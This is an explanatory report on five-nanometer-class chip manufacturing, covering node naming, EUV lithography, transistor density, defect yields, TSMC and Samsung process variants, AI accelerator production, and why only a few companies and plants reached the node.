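# Five-Nanometer Chipmaking and the Few Plants That Do It

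## From process node to finished AI chip

The five-nanometer node is a generation of chip manufacturing that entered volume production in 2020 at two companies, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and South Korea's Samsung. Makers of phones and laptops bought the first chips. AI chips began moving to the node in 2022, and most of those sold through 2025 were made on it. Because few companies can run the process, it interests governments and researchers who want to limit or monitor the building of powerful AI systems. A draft treaty on AI from 2025 estimates that probably only two or three plants support the version of the process that most AI chips use. If so, those plants are an obvious place for controls. Testing the estimate requires defining its terms, because no part of the chip measures five nanometers in the way the name suggests, and a "plant" can be a whole site or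 one building on it.

### Transistors, wafers and fabs

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. Current flows between two terminals, the source and the drain, and a voltage on a third terminal, the gate, turns that current on or off. Groups of transistors form arithmetic circuits and memory cells, and a large processor has billions of transistors. In commercial five-nanometer processes, the current runs through a thin upright fin of silicon with the gate wrapped over it, a design called a FinFET.

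A fab, or fabrication plant, builds transistors on wafers, which are discs of very pure silicon, 300 mm across at the advanced nodes. The fab processes each wafer whole, so trillions of transistors form together. The wafer is then cut into rectangular chips, or dies. In an AI chip, the logic die does the computing, and separate memory sits beside it. These logic dies are large, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that each wafer yields only dozens of usable accelerator dies.

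Lithography sets the chip's pattern by projecting ultraviolet light, shaped by a patterned plate called a mask, onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Shorter wavelengths let a single exposure resolve finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, use 13.5 nm light. A fab can still build a layer too dense for one exposure by splitting it over several patterning steps, but this multi-patterning adds masks, cost and chances for error. TSMC's five-nanometer process uses EUV on more than ten layers to reduce multi-patterning, but still needs 81 masks, according to TechRadar's *The future of leading-edge chips according to TSMC*.

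TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. In 2025 it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers, so the same company, and often the same site, serves phone makers, carmakers and AI firms. Counts of its plants can vary because one fab may include several buildings or production modules, which the industry calls phases and companies often equip for a single node. TSMC's 2025 annual report, for example, lists the Arizona subsidiary as one 12-inch fab, but the company also describes two facilities there. The first has produced "4nm" chips in volume since the fourth quarter of 2024, and construction of the second is complete.

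### What the number in a node name refers to

Until the mid-1990s, the number in a process node's name was a length. The label 0.35 micrometers (350 nm) accurately described the finest features on the leading chips that carried it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Status of Moore's Law*. The two most important dimensions were the gate length, which is the distance between source and drain, and the metal half-pitch, which is half the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next. For years they were nearly equal, and each generation shrank both by about 30 percent. A rectangle with sides 0.7 times as long has 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 times the area, so each new name stood for a doubling of transistors in the same space.

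Node names then stopped matching transistor dimensions, as the journalist Samuel Moore recounts in *The Node Is Nonsense* (2020). To gain speed, chipmakers first shortened the gate faster than everything else, and "130 nm" transistors had 70 nm gates. Later the gates nearly stopped shrinking while the numbers in the names kept falling. Intel's "22 nm" transistors of 2011 had 26 nm gates, a 40 nm half-pitch and fins 8 nm wide. At "7 nm" the gates were 15 nm long, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology*. Paolo Gargini, who leads the industry's roadmap at the engineering association IEEE, told Moore that the number had come to have "absolutely no meaning".

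Gargini's proposed replacement uses two distances that still limit how small a transistor can be. Contacted gate pitch is the minimum distance between one transistor's gate and the next, and metal pitch is the minimum distance between two neighbouring horizontal wires. Their product is a good estimate of the smallest area one transistor can occupy. For the five-nanometer generation, the 2020 roadmap gives a gate pitch of 48 nm and a metal pitch of 36 nm, for an area of 1,728 square nanometers. Half of that metal pitch is 18 nm, which is consistent with the roadmap's conclusion, reported by EDACafe (2020), that "5 nm" is an 18 nm node under the correct definition. Actual pitches vary between companies' processes.

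Transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimeter, is the measure that matters most to a chip's designer. If each transistor took up 1,728 square nanometers, about 580 million would fit in a square millimeter, but real circuits need extra room for wiring and for the layout of complete cells. The densest memory array that Moore found on TSMC's five-nanometer process has 286 million per square millimeter, and WikiChip, a reference site on chip technology, puts the density of TSMC's logic at about half that. A quoted density therefore depends on the mix of memory and logic being measured. In 2017 Mark Bohr, then at Intel, suggested using a weighted average of the densities of one simple logic cell and one complex one, with memory reported separately, but the industry has not settled on a standard. Michael Mayberry, Intel's chief technology officer at the time, doubted that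 any single number could measure how good a node is, because customers weigh speed and other qualities along with density.

In practice, then, "five-nanometer class" means a family of processes with similar density, whatever number the seller prints on them.

| Process | Company | Volume production from | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | TSMC | 2020 | First version |
| N5P | TSMC | 2021 | Faster N5 with compatible design rules |
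| N4 | TSMC | 2022 | Slightly denser N5 |
| 4N | TSMC | 2022 | Variant for NVIDIA, followed by 4NP |
| N4P | TSMC | 2023 | 11 percent faster than N5 |
| N4X | TSMC | 2024 | 6 percent faster than N4P, with more leakage current |
| 5LPE | Samsung | 2020 | Samsung's first "5 nm" process |
| 4LPE | Samsung | 2021 | Sold as "4 nm" |
| Intel 4 | Intel | 2023 | Intel's name for it until 2021 was "7 nm" |

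Chips sold as "4 nm" belong in this report because TSMC describes N4 as an enhanced version of N5. The N4 processes share N5's design rules, which are the minimum widths, spacings and shapes that a fab can reliably print, so a customer can move an N5 design to N4 fairly easily. N4P fits about 6 percent more transistors into a given area than N5, whereas N5 fitted about 80 percent more than N7, the node before it. Epoch AI treats NVIDIA's "4 nm" accelerators, the B200 and B300, as part of the N5 family and uses N5-family prices for their wafers. By the same reasoning, TSMC's "4nm" building in Arizona is a five-nanometer-class plant.

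Counting plants by their node labels can give badly wrong results. The OECD's *The chip landscape* compares the nodes Samsung advertises with those recorded in two commercial databases. Samsung's website offers both 4 nm and 5 nm. World Fab Watch, a database from the industry association SEMI, lists Samsung's foundry logic in production at 3, 8, 9, 11 and 28 nm, so a search for five-nanometer fabs would find none at Samsung. The database from the analysis firm TechInsights includes 5 nm but not 4 nm. SEMI also records only one feature size per fab, often the smallest the fab can make, which tends to overstate capacity at the newest nodes.

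### Why density matters for AI

Training or running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers. Much of this arithmetic can run in parallel, so a chip with more multipliers finishes sooner if data reaches them in time. A multiplier for a given number format takes roughly the same number of transistors at any node, so doubling transistor density fits about twice as many multipliers in the same area.

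A denser process fits more transistors on a chip without enlarging the die. Designers can also add transistors by making the die bigger, but AI chip designers have already used most of the room to do that. A lithography machine can expose only a limited field at once, which caps die size, and larger dies are more likely to contain a defect.

The second gain is more memory on the die. Caches, which hold data the processor will soon need again, are built from SRAM, a fast memory that uses six transistors for each bit. Smaller cells allow larger caches, and every number found in a cache saves a read from memory outside the die, which would be slower and use more energy.

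Energy is the third. Each time a transistor switches, it charges or discharges the capacitance of the wires and gates attached to it, which takes energy proportional to that capacitance times the square of the voltage. Shorter wires and smaller gates have less capacitance. TSMC therefore ties the computing capability of a process to the number of connected transistors and how fast they switch under such loads. TSMC claimed that N5 used 30 percent less power than N7 at the same speed, or ran 15 percent faster at the same power. In a data center with a fixed supply of electricity, lower energy per operation allows more computation.

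The multipliers can't work faster than data reaches them. In 2020, Moore described the link between logic and main memory as already a major bottleneck. AI chips address this with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed right beside the logic die. Because the memory and logic dies must be joined, packaging is a separate manufacturing stage.

### One accelerator from design to server

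Work on NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell-generation chip, began with the choice of a node, because each chip design is made for one process. The foundry supplies a process design kit, a package of data on what its process can print and how the resulting transistors behave. Engineers describe the chip's logic in abstract form, license some ready-made blocks from other firms and use design software, chiefly from Synopsys and Cadence, to turn the description into a physical layout. They simulate and check the design repeatedly. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. NVIDIA and AMD design their own accelerators. Google works with Broadcom on its Tensor Processing Units, and Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs the Trainium chips with help from Marvell and Alchip. All of them send their layouts to TSMC.

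**Masks.** The layout becomes a set of masks, one or more for each layer. Mask writers draw the pattern with light or an electron beam, and inspection tools search it for defects, since a flaw in a mask would reappear on every wafer. Light bends around small shapes, so software distorts the pattern in advance to compensate. TSMC offers mask-making as part of its foundry service.

**Wafer processing.** The fab deposits a thin layer of material, coats it with photoresist and exposes it in the lithography machine. A developer dissolves part of the resist, etching removes the material this uncovers, and the fab washes away the remaining resist. This cycle repeats through hundreds of steps. Between exposures, machines clean the wafer, polish it flat and implant foreign atoms to change how the silicon conducts. The fab makes the transistors first, then adds more than a dozen layers of metal wiring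 on top using much the same cycle. Robots carry the wafers between tools, and measuring instruments check for defects throughout so that the fab wastes fewer steps on bad wafers.

Manufacturers test finished wafers electrically, then saw them into individual dies. The yield is the share of dies that work. Epoch AI uses a typical range of 50 to 85 percent for advanced nodes, with large dies at the lower end. In its model, testing and cutting take about one to four weeks.

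TSMC packages AI chips with a method it calls CoWoS, for Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate. It places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer dense with wiring, and mounts the whole on a substrate that connects to the circuit board. Because the B200 has more than one logic die, it needs a version called CoWoS-L, in which slivers of silicon embedded in the interposer carry the densest connections. The B200 also carries 192 gigabytes of HBM. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung make that memory in their own fabs and must deliver it before packaging can begin. A packaging failure is expensive because it wastes both the working logic dies and the memory. Packaging and memory probably limited the supply of AI chips in 2024 and 2025 more than logic wafers did.

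**Server assembly.** The finished package goes onto a circuit board with power circuitry, and the board goes into a server. NVIDIA sells its data-center products as modules, subsystems or complete racks. One liquid-cooled Blackwell design links 72 of these processors, which NVIDIA calls GPUs (graphics processing units), with 36 of its Grace central processors. Some of NVIDIA's direct customers are equipment manufacturers, which build the systems that cloud companies and other buyers install. Foxconn, Quanta and Dell are in this kind of business.

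Making one chip takes several months. Epoch AI assumes that the logic wafer is finished about 10 weeks before the accelerator ships, with a plausible range of 8 to 14, and that the chip enters packaging, where it is joined to its HBM, about 8 weeks before shipping. A B200 shipped on June 30 would therefore have left the fab as part of a wafer around April 21 and entered CoWoS packaging around May 5. The two-week gap fits the time allowed for testing and cutting. The 10 weeks don't include the wafer's time in the fab.

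Sales figures therefore trail production by most of a quarter. If shipments are even across a 13-week quarter, the chips shipped in its first ten weeks used wafers finished in the previous quarter, so Epoch AI assigns 77 percent (10/13) of the logic demand to that earlier quarter. These lags are modelling assumptions, and unsold stock can make them much longer. According to a Reuters report that Epoch AI uses, NVIDIA held about 700,000 of its older H200 chips at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's model, more than a third of them were completed in the first half of that year.

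## 2018 to 2020: the first five-nanometer processes

TSMC broke ground on its first five-nanometer plant, Fab 18 in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, in January 2018. *TSMC Starts to Build Fab 18* (Shilov, 2018) reports that the company had made working SRAM cells on the process with satisfactory yields in mid-2017. In April 2019 TSMC (2019) announced that the design kit was complete and that N5 was in risk production, the stage at which a foundry runs early wafers before it has fully proven a process. Volume production began in the second quarter of 2020, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Expects 5nm to be 11% of 2020 Wafer Production (sub 16nm)* (2020). The first N5 chips on sale were phone processors, Apple's A14 and Huawei's Kirin 9000.

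TSMC presented N5 in December 2019 at the International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM), a leading conference on chip processes. In the paper's abstract, reprinted on *Logic*, TSMC's page of research summaries, the company claims about 1.84 times the logic density of N7. The paper omitted the pitches, and SemiWiki, an industry news site, reports that the organisers debated whether to accept it with so little data. Much of the public information about N5 therefore comes from analysts who estimated its dimensions or later measured them on finished chips, and their figures differ.

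### The resolution limit

The tightest wires on N5 have a pitch of 28 nm, compared with 40 nm on N7. Half of that pitch, 14 nm, is roughly the width of one wire. A standard formula gives the finest half-pitch that a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the angle of illumination, the mask design and the photoresist. Engineers can lower k1 with better techniques, but this makes the image harder to control, and k1 cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure.

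k1 has a lower limit because evenly spaced lines on a mask split light into separate beams, and the optics must capture at least two of them for the lines to appear on the wafer. The closer the lines, the further apart the beams spread. At the limit, two beams just fit through opposite edges of the lens, which happens when the pitch equals the wavelength divided by twice the numerical aperture. Half of that pitch is 0.25 times the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, so the minimum k1 is 0.25.

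For a 14 nm half-pitch, the two kinds of machine compare as follows:

- EUV, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and an aperture of 0.33: k1 = 14 × 0.33 / 13.5 = 0.34
- DUV, with a wavelength of 193 nm and an aperture of 1.35: k1 = 14 × 1.35 / 193 = 0.10

The DUV figure is for the best DUV machines, which use immersion lithography. They hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to raise the numerical aperture to 1.35. Their finest possible half-pitch is 0.25 × 193 nm / 1.35, or about 36 nm, so a fab without EUV would need multi-patterning for N5's densest wiring.

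A k1 of 0.34 is possible in one exposure but difficult. Samsung's first five-nanometer process, 5LPE, has a tightest metal pitch of 36 nm, which gives an easier k1 of 0.44. *Samsung Foundry Update 2019* (Dillinger, 2019) reported that Samsung planned a 28 nm pitch for its next process, 4LPE, and planned to expose that layer twice with EUV. TSMC's 2019 paper doesn't make clear whether N5's tightest layer takes one EUV exposure or two.

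### How an EUV machine makes and uses its light

The machine makes its 13.5 nm light from tin, because no ordinary lamp or laser produces enough light at that wavelength. A generator shoots about 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second through a vacuum chamber. One laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc, and a second, much stronger pulse turns the disc into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost many of their electrons. The plasma emits light at 13.5 nm, which a curved mirror collects and sends towards the mask.

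Air and glass absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine keeps the whole light path in a vacuum and uses mirrors where a DUV machine uses lenses. The mask is also a mirror, with the circuit pattern in an absorbing material on top. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, spaced so that their weak reflections reinforce one another, but it still reflects only about 70 percent of the light. At that rate, about 3 percent of the light remains after ten reflections.

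These losses made light-source power one of the main obstacles to using EUV in production. WikiChip's *Samsung 5 nm and 4 nm Update* links the slow start of Samsung's 7 nm process, which already used EUV, to the readiness of the machines. By late 2019 the machines had light sources of 250 watts or more and broke down less often, which made them good enough for volume production.

An EUV machine processes about 175 wafers per hour, compared with 300 for a DUV machine, according to Cutress (2019), in *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020*. But if one EUV exposure replaces four DUV exposures, the DUV machine completes 75 wafers per hour (300 / 4) for the same layer. EUV also removes the etching and cleaning steps that go with the extra exposures.

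Speed also depends on the dose, the light energy that each unit area of the wafer receives. An EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a DUV photon, so an equal dose contains about one fourteenth as many photons. With fewer photons, a spot is more likely to receive too few by chance, which may leave a contact hole closed or join two wires that should be separate. A fab can raise the dose to make such failures rarer, but each wafer then takes longer.

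SemiWiki reported industry talk, without naming a source, that Samsung used a very high dose on its critical layers and that TSMC's machines processed more than twice as many wafers in the same time. An IBM presentation on developing the five-nanometer process with Samsung lends this some support, because it said the engineers had raised the dose until yields were good and left Samsung to reduce it later.

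### Where N5 uses EUV

N5 uses EUV on up to 14 layers, though it has far more masks than that. TSMC applied EUV at steps where DUV would have needed several exposures. According to Draper (2020), in *TSMC Unveils Details of 5nm CMOS Production Technology Platform Featuring EUV*, these steps are the cuts that divide long lines into segments, the contacts to the transistors, the vias that connect one wiring layer to the next, and the metal lines. Wires higher up the chip are wider, so a cheaper DUV exposure is enough for them.

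TSMC said only that N5, its 5 nm process, used "more than 10" EUV layers. SemiWiki estimated about 15. WikiChip's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* estimates that TSMC's first 3 nm process has 25 EUV layers, nearly 80 percent more than N5, which implies about 14 on N5. That is about three times as many as on N7+, the 7 nm version that introduced EUV at TSMC.

The mask counts are estimates too, including the 81 often quoted for N5. TSMC showed only a bar chart of mask counts relative to its older 16 nm process. WikiChip's *TSMC Details 5 nm* measured the bars and assumed about 60 masks for the 16 nm process, which gives 87 for N7, 81 for N5 and 115 for a hypothetical N5 without EUV. SemiWiki's estimates are 78 for N7 and 70 for N5. The decrease from N7 to N5 is not in doubt. StatNano (2019) reported that Geoffrey Yeap, the paper's lead author, called N5 the first new process "in quite a long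 time" to need fewer masks than its predecessor.

TSMC was less consistent about how many DUV masks each EUV mask replaced. Its paper gave the number as more than four, the conference speaker said more than three, and one diagram showed a case of five. WikiChip's totals fit the speaker's figure. If 14 EUV masks cut the total from 115 to 81, they replaced 48 DUV masks, or about 3.4 each.

### Faster transistors and smaller cells

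EUV made finer patterns possible, but shrinking a transistor doesn't by itself make it faster. Logic circuits pair n-type transistors, in which electrons carry the current, with p-type transistors, in which holes do. Holes are the vacancies left by missing electrons, and they move through silicon more slowly than electrons.

TSMC gave N5's p-type transistors a new channel material, which it at first refused to name. TSMC's *High Mobility Channel* now identifies the material as silicon-germanium and describes N5 as the first advanced logic process in production to use it this way. Germanium atoms are larger than silicon atoms, so when a thin layer of the alloy grows on silicon, the silicon beneath forces the layer's atoms closer together. This compression helps holes move. Draper reports that the new channel carries about 18 percent more current than an equivalent silicon fin.

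Wiring was another problem, because thinner wires have more resistance, which delays signals. This delay had grown considerably between TSMC's 16 nm and 7 nm processes. On N5, TSMC kept the resistance and capacitance of the tightest wires close to N7's by using EUV, thinning the wires' linings and filling the trenches with copper in a new way.

TSMC also offered options for large, fast processors. Transistors that switched on at an unusually low voltage had a 25 percent higher peak speed than N7's but leaked more current. Cells with three fins per transistor instead of two gained another 10 percent. Denser capacitors in the upper layers steadied the supply voltage and raised the maximum speed by about 4 percent.

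How much denser N5 is than N7 depends on what one compares. WikiChip estimated N5's pitches and from them calculated 171 million transistors per square millimeter, a gain of 1.87 times, which is close to TSMC's claim of 1.84. Cutress multiplied N7's density by TSMC's figure and got 177 million, while SemiWiki chose a gate pitch to fit the claim and got 185 million. Angstronomics' *the truth of tsmc 5nm* later measured the transistors in images of Apple's A15, another N5 chip, and found a gate pitch of 51 nm and logic cells 210 nm tall. It put these into the weighted average that Mark Bohr had proposed, which combines a simple cell of 4 transistors, 3 gate pitches wide, with a complex cell of 32 transistors, 19 gate pitches wide:

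0.6 × 4 / (3 × 51 × 210) + 0.4 × 32 / (19 × 51 × 210) = 0.0001376 transistors per square nanometer

N5's density works out to 137.6 million transistors per square millimeter. The same method gives 90.6 million for N7, so N5 is 1.52 times as dense. The smaller gate pitch and cell height account for a factor of 1.28. The remaining factor of 1.19 comes from placing neighbouring cells closer together, with one unused gate between them instead of the two in N7.

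TSMC had based its 1.84 figure on layouts of a complete Arm processor core. Angstronomics accepts that a whole core is a more realistic test than a pair of cells. But a designer can make the same core smaller by designing it for a lower speed, and the foundry chooses which two versions to compare. Apple's A14 averages about 134 million transistors per square millimeter over the whole chip. That average includes memory and other circuits, so it is only a rough check, but it is much closer to the measured figure than to 171 million.

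A whole chip shrinks less than its logic because its memory and analog circuits shrink less. TSMC expected a typical mobile chip with 60 percent logic, 30 percent memory and 10 percent analog circuits to become 35 to 40 percent smaller. By TSMC's own figures, density rose by a factor of 1.84 for logic, about 1.35 for memory and 1.2 for analog, so the chip would take up 0.6/1.84 + 0.3/1.35 + 0.1/1.2 = 0.63 of its original area. With the measured factor of 1.52 for logic, the chip would shrink by only about 30 percent.

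AI chips don't reach N5's highest density either. Angstronomics calculates 92.3 million transistors per square millimeter for the faster three-fin cells and notes that this is close to the average for NVIDIA's H100, an AI accelerator from 2022. A designer who uses only those cells gives up about a third of the logic density for speed.

### Samsung's 5LPE

Samsung took a smaller step with 5LPE, which extended its 7 nm process, 7LPP, and kept the same basic transistors and memory cells. The main change was a shorter logic cell with two fins per transistor and narrower gaps between neighbours. In WikiChip's assessment, Samsung lowered the risk of each new process by changing little at a time, but fell behind TSMC in the years between its larger redesigns.

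| | TSMC N5 | Samsung 5LPE |
|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 51 nm | 57 nm (54 nm in Samsung's 2019 plans) |
| Tightest metal pitch | 28 nm | 36 nm |
| Height of densest logic cell | 210 nm | 216 nm |
| Logic density, million transistors per mm² | about 138 | about 127 |
| Smallest memory cell | 0.021 µm² | 0.026 µm² |
| EUV layers | up to 14 | slightly more than the "high single digit" number at 7 nm |
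| Logic density compared with own 7 nm process | 1.84 times claimed, 1.52 measured | 1.33 times claimed |
| Speed or power compared with own 7 nm process | 15 percent faster or 30 percent less power | 10 percent faster or 20 percent less power |

The two processes are more similar than their metal pitches make them look. N5's 28 nm pitch applies to the lowest wiring layer. On the second metal layer, which sets the cell height, the pitch is 35 nm for N5 and 36 nm for Samsung's process. Both cells are six of these pitches tall, so their heights differ by only 3 percent.

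Samsung's gate pitch is less certain. Ko, Choi and colleagues (2020) described two gate pitches on the same chip in their conference paper on 5LPE, one for fast blocks and one for low-power blocks. WikiChip lists them as 60 nm and 54 nm, while other published comparisons list 57 nm. The 57 nm figure doesn't fit well with a density of 127 million, because Bohr's formula gives about 120 million at that pitch and 126 million at 54 nm. Dillinger's table lists a higher density, 134.9 million. N5 is denser on any of these figures, but by less than analysts expected in 2019.

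The difference in memory is larger and less open to dispute. A memory cell on 5LPE is about 25 percent larger in area than one on N5, so the same cache takes up more of the die. In early 2020, TSMC published a conference paper on a 135-megabit memory test chip that ran at 4.1 GHz on 0.85 volts, according to SemiWiki.

Samsung's 4LPE largely closed the logic density gap with N5, reaching 136.5 million transistors per square millimeter according to Angstronomics. It arrived 16 months after N5, in much smaller volumes and with low reported yields, and it was still slower and less power-efficient.

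### Defects and yield

A process can meet every target for density and speed and still be useless for large chips. Particles, misprinted shapes and faulty connections land more or less at random across a wafer, so large dies suffer most. If defects fall independently and any one of them ruins a die, the share of working dies is

yield = exp(−area × defect density)

TSMC reported at IEDM in 2019 that its N5 test chip yielded about 80 percent on average and more than 90 percent on the best wafers. The company did not give the chip's area, so Cutress calculated it. The chip held 256 million bits of memory at 0.021 square micrometers each, for a total of 5.376 square millimeters. Memory made up 30 percent of the chip, so the whole chip would measure 17.92 square millimeters, or 0.1792 square centimeters. Solving the yield formula for the defect density gives −ln(0.80) / 0.1792, or about 1.2 defects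 per square centimeter. Cutress's online calculator gave 1.271, which matches a slightly different formula in which the defect density varies from place to place.

| Die | Area | Yield at 1.2 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 test chip | 17.92 mm² | 80% | 98% |
| Phone processor (Apple A14) | 88 mm² | about 33% | 92% |
| AI accelerator (NVIDIA H100) | 814 mm² | less than 0.01% | 44% |

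At the 2019 rate, about one H100-sized die in 25,000 would have worked. A wafer holds roughly 60 dies of that size, so a fab would have had to process about 400 wafers to get one good chip. A phone processor would have been expensive but possible to make at that stage, which helps explain why phone chips are the first made on a new process.

The defect density estimate of 1.2 depends on the inferred chip area. Cutress left out the control circuits that memory arrays need between and around the cells. WikiChip's estimate of 32 megabits per square millimeter includes them, which implies a chip of about 27 square millimeters and a defect density closer to 0.8. At that rate, about one H100-sized die in 900 would work, so the conclusion for AI chips would hardly change.

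By August 2020 TSMC was reporting 0.10 to 0.11 defects per square centimeter on N5 and expected to go below 0.10 the next quarter, according to *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* (Cutress, 2020). This looks like a tenfold improvement in eight months, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable. An outsider inferred the earlier figure from a test chip packed with dense memory and without any repair circuits, while the later one is TSMC's own measure. TSMC's charts also showed fewer defects on N5 than on N7 at the same stage of development.

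Cutress suggests that EUV was part of the reason. Replacing four DUV steps with one EUV step should reduce defects, as long as the EUV step doesn't add too many of its own. De Maesschalck (2021) reports that TSMC gave the same explanation in June 2021, when it announced that N5's yields had passed the best of any version of its 7 nm process. However, TSMC did not publish data that would separate the effect of EUV from ordinary learning. The company's 2020 IEDM paper covered how well the finished transistors last, and the SemiWiki columnist chipguy reports that N5 did better than earlier nodes on this too.

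The yield formula counts a die with a single defect as lost, but chip companies can sell many such dies. An AI chip consists largely of copies of the same computing block. The H100's die has 144 of these blocks, and NVIDIA sells its main version with 132 switched on. NVIDIA can therefore still sell a die with up to 12 faulty blocks at full price. Memory arrays often have spare rows and columns that can replace faulty ones.

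Suppose, for illustration, that repeated blocks cover 70 percent of an 814 square millimeter die and that any defect in the other 30 percent is fatal. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, the average die has 0.8 defects, so a die almost never has more than 12 faulty blocks. The saleable share is then the chance that the other 30 percent has no defects, exp(−0.3 × 8.14 × 0.1), or 78 percent, compared with 44 percent if every defect were fatal. At the 2019 defect rate, the same design would have yielded less than 5 percent, so switching off faulty blocks could not have made up for an immature process.

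### The variants that followed

TSMC improved N5 in small steps and kept its basic dimensions. N4 has the same 51 nm gate pitch and 28 nm metal pitch as N5, so it needs the same kind of lithography. The variants differ mainly in how TSMC tuned the transistors, simplified the manufacturing steps and arranged the cells.

- **N5P** offered about 5 percent more speed than N5 at the same power, or 10 percent less power at the same speed.
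- **N4** raised logic density by about 4 percent.
- **N4P**, which TSMC announced in October 2021, was 6 percent faster than N4 and 22 percent more power-efficient than N5. It also needed fewer masks, which shortens production and removes some chances for defects.
- **N4X** is for processors that put speed ahead of power use. TSMC designed it to run at 1.2 volts and above, with lower resistance in some of the metal layers.
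- **N4C**, planned for 2025, is a cheaper version with a target of 8.5 percent lower cost.

The two variants that matter most for AI have the least public information. NVIDIA used 4N for the H100 and 4NP for the B200. Despite the similar name, 4N is a separate offering from N4. TSMC has not published the pitches or density of either NVIDIA variant, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement from one NVIDIA generation to the next came from the process and how much from the chip's design.

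## 2018 to 2023: why so few companies and plants followed

TSMC and Samsung had the five-nanometer class to themselves for about three years, until Intel joined them in 2023. Older nodes have far more producers. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, counted the companies that in 2019 could make chips at a given node or a newer one, or planned to:

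| Node | Mass production began | Companies at this node or a newer one |
|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | 1999 | 94 |
| 90 nm | 2003 | 48 |
| 45 nm | 2007 | 26 |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 16 |
| 16 nm | 2014 | 12 |
| 10 nm | 2016 | 5 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 3 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 3 |

TSMC, Samsung and Intel were the three companies at 5 nm, though Intel had only plans at that point. Two large foundries had recently dropped out, and both explained why in some detail.

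### The foundries that stopped

United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), once a major Taiwanese rival to TSMC, decided in 2017 not to move to 10 nm. Two years later its co-presidents, Jason Wang and SC Chien, explained the decision to Han and Shen in *A new chapter for UMC*. Wang said that UMC, with annual revenue of about $5 billion, could afford to develop new processes. But building the capacity to sell them required much more money, and the company was still carrying the cost of its 28 nm capacity. It therefore held capital spending to about $700 million a year.

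According to Chien, UMC had earlier run into trouble at 130 nm and lost market share and revenue, which left it less money for research, so it fell further behind. UMC (2025) later gave a similar account, citing the large investment required and a market in which the winner takes the rewards.

GlobalFoundries got further, developing a 7 nm process and installing EUV machines in its Fab 8 in Malta, New York, before putting the process on hold indefinitely in August 2018. GlobalFoundries (2018) said it did so because fewer "fabless" clients, which design chips but own no fabs, were designing for the newest nodes. In Moore's *GlobalFoundries CTO on Why the Company Abandoned the “Bleeding Edge”*, the company's technology chief, Gary Patton, added that research costs were rising while each new node needed less capacity, so the return on investment kept falling.

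Patton also told Shilov and Cutress (2018), in *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development*, that technical problems played no part. The schedule is some reason for caution about this claim. GlobalFoundries had planned risk production for early 2018, but by August no customer had completed a 7 nm design for it. AMD, its main customer, had designed its first 7 nm product for TSMC from the start.

The financial explanation is convincing even without a technical failure. GlobalFoundries had only one leading-edge fab over which to spread its development costs. Shilov and Cutress estimated that a second large fab or an expansion, plus one or two more nodes, would cost another $10 billion to $15 billion. GlobalFoundries' owner, the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, had already spent more than $20 billion in ten years and wanted profits. Stopping after 7 nm was also a poor option, because customers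 choosing a foundry want to know that it will offer the node after next.

According to SemiWiki, many of GlobalFoundries' customers never intended to use 7 nm, and those that did needed more wafers than the company could make. Some worried that 7 nm would take money from the older processes they relied on. After GlobalFoundries abandoned 7 nm, AMD moved its 7 nm work to TSMC.

### Intel's late start with EUV

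Intel kept developing more advanced processes but lost its lead. It delayed its 10 nm process until 2019, five years after its previous node, as IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development* reported. Intel had designed the process for DUV machines. In April 2018 Brian Krzanich, then its chief executive, blamed the slow improvement in yields on the amount of multi-patterning this required. But TSMC also made its first 7 nm chips without EUV and produced them in volume in 2018, so the lack of EUV can't fully explain Intel's delay.

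Node names make Intel's delay look longer than it was. Wong and Plummer, in *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, treat Intel's 10 nm as roughly equal to its rivals' 7 nm, and Intel's 7 nm to their 5 nm. Intel's 7 nm process, renamed Intel 4, was its first to use EUV and came about three years after N5.

This added a third company to the five-nanometer class, but in practice AI chip designers could still choose only between TSMC and Samsung. Intel mostly made chips to its own designs and did not manufacture custom chips for others at scale (Khan, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, 2021).

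### What Fab 18 cost

TSMC broke ground on its first five-nanometer plant, Fab 18 in Tainan, in January 2018. TSMC (2018) said it would invest more than NT$500 billion (about $17 billion) in the fab and about NT$700 billion in five-nanometer technology as a whole. The fab would have three phases and make more than a million wafers a year. At its rate of capital spending, UMC would have needed 24 years to spend $17 billion.

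Most of a fab's cost is equipment, as much as 80 percent according to Khan and Flynn. Wafers also have to stay in a clean room, where filters keep the air almost free of particles. Fab 18's clean rooms cover more than 160,000 square meters, about 25 football fields. TSMC's Fab 15, begun in 2010 and comparable in wafer capacity, was planned with 104,000 square meters of clean room and a budget of NT$300 billion. Shilov attributes part of the growth to the additional EUV machines. Overall, Fab 18 needed about 50 percent more clean-room space and two thirds more money than Fab 15.

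These costs hardly fall when a fab makes fewer wafers. If TSMC spread $17 billion over five years of full production, the cost would be about $3,400 per wafer. At half capacity it would be $6,800, before any spending on materials, labor or research.

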